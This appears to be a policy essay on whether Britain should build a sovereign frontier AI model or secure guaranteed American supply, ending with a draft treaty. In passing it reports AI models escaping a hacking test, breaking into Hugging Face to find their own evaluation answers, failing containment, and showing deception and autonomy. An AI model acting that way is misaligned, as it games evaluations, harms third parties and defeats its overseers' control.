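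Lumen Sovereign, which Cosine bills as a frontier model, is very unlikely on these figures to match GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. It could still be a good specialist model for banks and defence contractors, which is closer to what its backers have asked for.

### A home-built model as insurance

BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026) argues that a British model would help protect the country against disaster. If an enemy cut the undersea cables and satellite links, Britain would still have AI to defend its networks and analyse the sensor data used to protect its airspace. British engineers could also adapt the model quickly to a new threat without needing anyone's permission, and sensitive defence data would stay in the country. BAE is one of Lumen Sovereign's backers, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

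Most of these benefits come from having a model on British computers, and it doesn't much matter who trained it. An air-gapped Gemini would keep working if a cable were cut. So would an open-weight model, which British engineers could also alter freely. If Britain built its own model, it would also know what went into the training data, which would reduce the risk of hidden faults that comes with using somebody else's weights, and it would have people who know how to make the next version.

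Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the House of Commons science committee used the June order as evidence that Britain cannot count on allies for technology. The committee criticised the government for treating sovereignty as leverage, the idea that Britain can be secure without owning every part of a technology if it is strong in some of them. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that leverage "may not be sufficient". AISI is one of the best examples of British leverage in AI, and what happened to it a few months later supports her warning.

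The first argument against Lumen Sovereign is that if American supply stopped tomorrow, a British bank or ministry could download a free open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. As insurance, the British model is worth only as much as it improves on the best free one, and for general work it could easily be worse. Britain would also have to keep paying for new models, because one trained in 2026 would be badly out of date by 2028. Singapore stopped training its national models from scratch and now adapts other people's for a small fraction of the cost. Leicht also advises smaller powers to import frontier AI. Money and engineers that Britain puts into a trailing model are not available for AISI or for securing government networks.

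Supporters of a national model reasonably reply that the free models may not remain available. The best ones are Chinese, and some defence contractors would refuse to run them whatever the test results. Companies can also stop publishing weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship. If American supply ended and there were no more good open-weight models, a country that had never trained a large model would be starting from nothing.

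But this argument for keeping a capable team and a large computer does not require the team's product to be used across the economy. Britain could store the best open-weight models as a fallback now and fund a modest training programme as one for later. Pooling the programme with other middle powers would spread the cost. On the evidence so far, a general-purpose British rival to the American models looks like poor value at anything near current budgets, but a specialist model for old defence and banking software is worth trying.

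The government could find out fairly cheaply whether Lumen Sovereign deserves further public money. It could fine-tune an open-weight model on the same banking or defence work and have AISI compare the two on tasks that neither developer had seen. If the adapted model did as well, Britain could save the cost of training from scratch.

### The American chips underneath

Cosine says its model won't depend on foreign infrastructure at any stage. The Next Web points out that Isambard-AI, like British "sovereign" AI generally, runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. AISI's tests of American models also depend on American chips, but this adds little risk because AISI already needs the cooperation of the American companies that make the models.

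Cosine's dependence on American chips would cause trouble more slowly than dependence on a hosted model. The chips are in Bristol, and an export order could not switch off a computer that Britain already has. Isambard-AI could go on training and running models until too many parts failed, but Britain could not buy more chips. Its one large machine, and any model trained on it, would fall further behind each year as American companies moved to newer chips. In this respect the chips are more like Trident missiles than any AI model on sale is, because Britain possesses them and needs the United States mainly for replacements.

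## Existing and proposed agreements to supply allies

A firm promise to keep Britain supplied with American chips and models would have to come from the US government, because the companies that sell them cannot overrule it. Britain could use two general US offers, a memorandum on technology and a programme to promote American AI exports, but neither guarantees anyone a frontier model.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

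The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. In the full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the governments "intend" to work together to build data centres, give researchers access to computing and create scientific datasets. Joint research programmes would develop models for fields such as biotechnology and fusion. The governments would also promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models".

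The memorandum does not promise the "sustained access to U.S. frontier AI labs" that Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, though mostly critical of the deal, expected it to ensure. Its closest provision is a plan for AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to exchange staff and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. It gives AISI no right to see a model before release, so the White House did not break a promise when it interrupted AISI's access a year later. The memorandum also does not commit Britain to staying out of frontier AI.

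The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits no money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on a date. The memorandum also starts to operate only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, and this condition has caused most of the trouble. The deal fell through almost at once, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The governments were arguing about American farm products, British online safety rules and Britain's 2 per cent Digital Services Tax on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users.

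Talks restarted in February 2026, but by late October the governments had settled neither the tax nor the safety rules. Washington had also threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. American technology companies had announced £31 billion of British investment alongside the deal, and Kirkwood reports that they have since dropped some of those pledges. The Polaris Sales Agreement does not depend on a trade deal, so a dispute about food or taxes gives Washington no legal reason to withhold missiles.

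Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, announced a separate defence partnership in New York on 22 September 2026. It links the Pentagon's AI office with a £100 million British taskforce meant to speed up the armed forces' use of AI, according to *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026). The two bodies will work on "trusted, interoperable" systems to protect infrastructure, airspace and sea lanes. Koopman mentions no commitment to supply models. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from AISI.

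### The American AI Exports Program

The exports programme helps American companies sell AI abroad as a package of chips, data centres, models and applications. The companies form consortia and compete for federal support. The Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026, according to *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) from CNAS, an American security think tank. The Atlantic Council describes new financing through the World Bank and two American government lenders, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help buyers use AI in public services.

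Allied firms can take part. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* gives the example of a British cloud provider joining an American-led consortium. A British firm might then run the data centre and fine-tune a model supplied by an American firm, an arrangement that resembles the Polaris division of labour. But the federal support goes to the sellers, and it does not appear to give the buyer any claim on the US government if the service stops.

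The programme also does not seem to require buyers to give up building their own models, though its supporters would make that less attractive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, argues that the United States should become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. The effort would concentrate on treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. The government would bring exporters together, use diplomacy to find customers and calm their worries about sovereignty, and help finance projects where capital is scarce. The report criticises chip sales for "sovereignty projects unlikely to succeed". A country that wanted chips to train a national model might therefore get less help than one that wanted to run American models.

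Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objected that such packages would tie allies into "dependent tech ecosystems". CNAS takes this fear seriously and wants the programme to offer technical protection as well as assurances. It recommends confidential computing, which can hide a government's data even from the company that owns the computers. It would also offer open-weight models to countries willing to trade performance for control, and keep frontier models in closed services for trusted buyers. These measures would address a government's fear of American spying. A government that feared losing the service would still have to choose between the best models, which could be withdrawn, and weaker ones that it could keep.

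### Exchanging data centres for access

Leicht proposes firmer agreements called "compute for access". A country and a major developer would sign a long-term framework built around data centres. The government would negotiate directly for the models it needed, and the framework would set guarantees and conditions for later contracts between the developer and local companies. Leicht sees OpenAI's Stargate projects as an early version, though most are too limited to supply a whole economy. Leicht also thinks much of the Technology Prosperity Deal pointed in the right direction.

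The agreements are meant to deal with three risks. The mildest is overcharging, in which the supplier raises its prices or stops including the full-strength model. Leicht recommends that countries rely on competition to prevent this, by avoiding data-centre deals that tie them to one developer and by owning the software around the models so that they can replace one with another. Britain's Sovereign Harness contract is a small attempt at this.

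Throttling is harder to prevent. Every answer from a model uses computing capacity, and a company that runs short may use its chips for training or for customers at home instead. It might also restrict supply to keep prices up, as the oil exporters' group OPEC does. The buyer could not easily tell a real shortage from an excuse. Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several countries and building some at home, although that is expensive. Britain did not face this risk with Polaris, because an American shortage would not have removed missiles already aboard British submarines.

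The most serious risk is a complete cut-off, which Leicht thinks would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June order was a brief cut-off of this kind, and the damage was evidently limited, since Britain agreed to closer defence cooperation with the United States three months later. To prepare, Leicht proposes that allies run their most sensitive applications in secure national data centres, under suitable contracts. They would also keep a shared fallback developer, such as the French company Mistral, whose models are somewhat behind the frontier.

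Developers would make most of the promises in these agreements, so the promises could do a lot to protect allies from overcharging but little to protect them from an American export order.

### Joining an American project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the American government, democratic allies and leading companies pay for very large computers and train frontier models on them together. Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that produced the F-35. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, allied governments share the cost, and three tiers of membership determine how much technology each country receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield mentions Polaris and Trident only in a list of other possible analogies.

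The United States might agree because it needs resources its allies have. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chip-making machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and Britain and Canada have skilled researchers. If the United States excluded these countries, they could in theory use the same resources for a rival project. Belfield accepts that the threat is weak, since the East Asian allies rely on American military protection.

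Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its allies, who could object or leave. The computers would be in the United States under American security, and the American government would have first use of the results. Britain would therefore have more influence over a model's development than it has over a Trident missile's, but it would possess the finished model much less fully and might keep nothing if it left the project.

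### Pooling with other middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint AI developer that would not include the United States. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills and resources that cannot stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent, or limit its use of them and grow weaker. The joint developer would guarantee its members access to its models. Members would contribute money, computing, data or staff, and might receive licensing rights in proportion. Appointed managers would run the project so that it did not have to wait for every government to agree.

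The blueprint projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $500 million in 2025, and the computer for it will cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford one such run and one such computer, but a developer needs many experiments and several generations of runs and computers. The projection may also be too low, since its figure for a 2026 run is $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's chief executive had expected between $5 billion and $10 billion.

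Computing power is the larger difficulty. According to the blueprint, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the rest of the G7 together had 79,000. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. At that minimum, the five together would have about half as many chips as the United States had in 2025, although newer chips would be more powerful. The chips would also be mostly American, so US export restrictions could slow the project. The blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to return.

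IPPR proposes a less expensive use for pooled resources. It thinks Britain alone is unlikely to control a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot do without. A group of middle powers might control enough of the chain to become indispensable, and could then negotiate better terms for American models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also calls for Britain to promote such cooperation. In separate advice to middle powers, Chatham House suggests offering frontier companies specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing.

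This is the proposal most like Britain's nuclear bargain. The difficulty is deciding what Britain would offer in place of its warhead work. Its best offer is AISI's testing, which did not protect Britain in September. Dutch chip-making machines would be far harder for Washington to replace, but the Netherlands would have to be willing to risk its relations with the United States for the group.

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access is not the whole problem. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test, reached the internet and broke into the company Hugging Face to look for the answers to their own evaluation. A government with guaranteed access to those models would have had no say in how OpenAI trained or contained them, whereas members of a multinational partnership could make those decisions themselves. This argument gets little attention in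 most countries. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes that the foreign reaction to the Fable order was mainly about American power, although the episode also drew attention to dangerous capabilities.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that a partnership would not automatically be safer. They also estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI computing capacity. New techniques let data centres in different countries train one model together, but nobody has yet shown that the newest ones work at the scale of the largest models. A successful partnership would also add a frontier developer to the race, whereas a Polaris-style deal is meant to reduce the number of such developers.

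### A draft agreement for Britain

None of these proposals would let Britain possess the supplied item under a government's promise, as it does with Trident. If Britain sought such an arrangement for a small group of users (its cyber defenders, intelligence agencies and armed forces), a treaty with the United States might contain the following terms.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Same version | Britain receives the strongest model that American agencies use for the same work, with the same restrictions lifted |
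| Updates | Each new version arrives within 14 days of its first use by an American agency |
| Custody | Britain holds the full weights at two sites, with British operators and no foreign lock on use |
| Security | Both sites meet the standard that the United States sets for its own copies, and American officials may inspect them |
| Onward transfer | Britain needs American consent to give anyone outside the agreed group access |
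| Cut-off | Either side gives a year's notice, deliveries continue during that year, and Britain keeps every version it has received |
| Rival models | The British government trains no frontier model of its own while deliveries continue |

### What private ownership changes

Private companies also built Polaris, but for the US Navy, which could add Britain's missiles to its own order. Frontier AI developers build models for themselves and their customers, so the American government does not own the weights and cannot promise them to Britain.

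The US government could nationalise a developer, but Belfield considers this very unlikely. Paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking a company for less would provoke a long legal and political fight. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but a company might argue that an order for its service does not oblige it to hand over its model weights. The most practical route is for the government to buy a licence that includes the right to supply named allies. A developer would charge a great deal for this, and could refuse.

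The licence would need to cover more than one company. If Britain had a treaty only for OpenAI's models and Anthropic moved ahead, Britain would receive the second-best model. Washington would therefore have to promise to obtain a similar licence from any developer whose models its own agencies used. Washington might fail, since Anthropic has already refused the Pentagon's terms. Even if it succeeded, Britain would depend on Washington's contract with a company as well as on Washington.

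### How each clause would work

Britain could partly check that it had the same version as the United States. AISI would test the British copy, its American counterpart would test an American one, and the results should match. The comparison would expose a weaker British model or an extra filter, but not a stronger model that the company had shown only to American officials. British liaison staff inside the American programme might notice such a model. Either Washington or the company could break this clause, and the company could do so quietly because it decides when a model is ready to release.

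Delivery dates are easier to check. If American agencies had started using Mythos 5 on its release date, 9 June 2026, Britain's copy would have been due by 23 June. The export order came on 12 June, so Washington would have had to exempt Britain or break the treaty, and no court could realistically have forced it to deliver the weights. But if the weights had arrived on the day of release, Britain could have run Mythos 5 throughout the 18-day ban. Prompt delivery would therefore protect Britain better than stricter legal wording. The treaty should also authorise exports of future versions in advance, so the company would not need a new licence each time.

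Once the weights were in Britain, British guards could enforce the custody clause. The company could still break it by hiding a lock in the software, so British engineers would need to inspect all the code that runs the model. A developer with thousands of other customers would be reluctant to reveal that code. Britain would also want two sites, because a single site is easy to lose. CNAS reports that Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three regional data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where rules requiring data to stay in the country made it harder to switch to computers elsewhere.

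Inspections and access records would enforce the security and transfer clauses, which Britain or one of its employees could break. The treaty would have to ban distillation as well as copying. If a private company owns the model, the transfer rule also protects its sales, since the company would not want British banks to use the government's copy instead of paying for the commercial service. The treaty would therefore do little for the wider economy.

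Britain could enforce only part of the cut-off clause. It could keep running the versions it held if Washington's licence from the company was permanent, but a standard commercial licence, like Google's, would require deletion when the licence ended. Britain could not enforce the year of continued deliveries, which would be worth more because old versions lose value quickly. It could prepare for a cut-off by having its own engineers learn to maintain the system. The Bennett School similarly recommends rewriting Britain's partnerships with technology companies to include knowledge transfer and joint development. The clause should also rule out suspension over unrelated disputes, given what happened to the Technology Prosperity Deal.

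### A promise not to build a rival

The promise to abstain would need to define a frontier model, perhaps by the number of calculations used in training. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny, which regulators would raise over time. If each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the machine would need about a year and a half to reach that total, so a promise to stay below it would restrict Britain little with its present equipment.

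Enforcing the promise would require monitoring British computers. Belfield's proposals for a wider agreement on chips include registers of who holds them, reports on how data centres use them, and inspections. Chips might also block a very large training run until every party had approved it. This would give the United States a veto over some uses of British computers, and Britain would want to be sure the same mechanism could not stop it from running a model it already had.

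Private ownership also makes it unclear whom the promise would bind. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a promise that nobody in Britain would train a frontier model would stop one of the main American suppliers from using its own laboratory. If the promise exempted foreign companies, it would restrain only British firms. The draft therefore covers only the British government, so a private British company could still compete using investors' money, but not the state's.

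The Tony Blair Institute argues that full self-sufficiency in AI is too expensive and slow for most countries. If so, Britain would be promising not to do something it would not have done anyway, and Washington has little reason to offer anything in return. The promise could still harm Britain later, because an American official could stop deliveries in a day, while Britain would need years to rebuild a team it had disbanded. Britain should therefore insist that its obligation end as soon as a delivery is late, and keep a small training programme below the threshold.

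### Theft, loss of control and dependence

Washington's strongest reason to refuse such a treaty is that someone might steal the weights. Belfield cites a scale of security levels, from 1 to 5, developed by the American research organisation RAND. In 2024 no frontier company had reached level 3, the level likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Protection against a determined state needs level 4 or 5, which would mean intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. Many AI researchers would dislike working under these conditions.

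Britain could plausibly reply that its copy might be safer than the company's own, since its intelligence agencies already work this way, but another copy still adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each well-guarded site has a 2 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year. With one American site and two British ones, the chance of at least one theft is about 6 per cent. If ten allies each had two sites, it would be about 35 per cent. A supplier could therefore reasonably accept Britain and refuse the next nine countries that asked. Britain also has an unhappy precedent in Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the wartime atomic bomb project.

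The supplier would also worry about losing control of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain models they had built and knew well. A British team with its own safeguards would be one more operator that could make this mistake, and the damage might fall on American companies. British officials could cite the same incidents in objections of their own. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, AISI found Mythos 5 behaving with a degree of autonomy and deception that it had never seen so clearly outside a deliberate test. Under the draft treaty, Britain would install such models on sensitive networks with no say in the training that produced this behaviour.

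Britain's other objections concern dependence. A treaty would make Britain less likely to be "cut off at the whim of its partners", in the Commons science committee's phrase (quoted in Information Matters, 2026, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*). But it would encourage the government to organise its defences around American models, which would make any cut-off more damaging. Just Security argues that Britain accepted too much dependence in the Technology Prosperity Deal even though it was negotiating from relative strength. That position would weaken if Britain disbanded its own teams in return for supply.

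A technical compromise might reduce the fear of theft without giving Washington control over use. The weights could sit inside sealed hardware at the British sites. British operators could run and fine-tune the model on their own, but copying the weights out would require both a British and an American key. The Thor missiles also had dual-key control, but their American key was needed for use. The hardware would have to be secure enough to satisfy Washington and open enough for British engineers to confirm that the American key could not also switch the model off.
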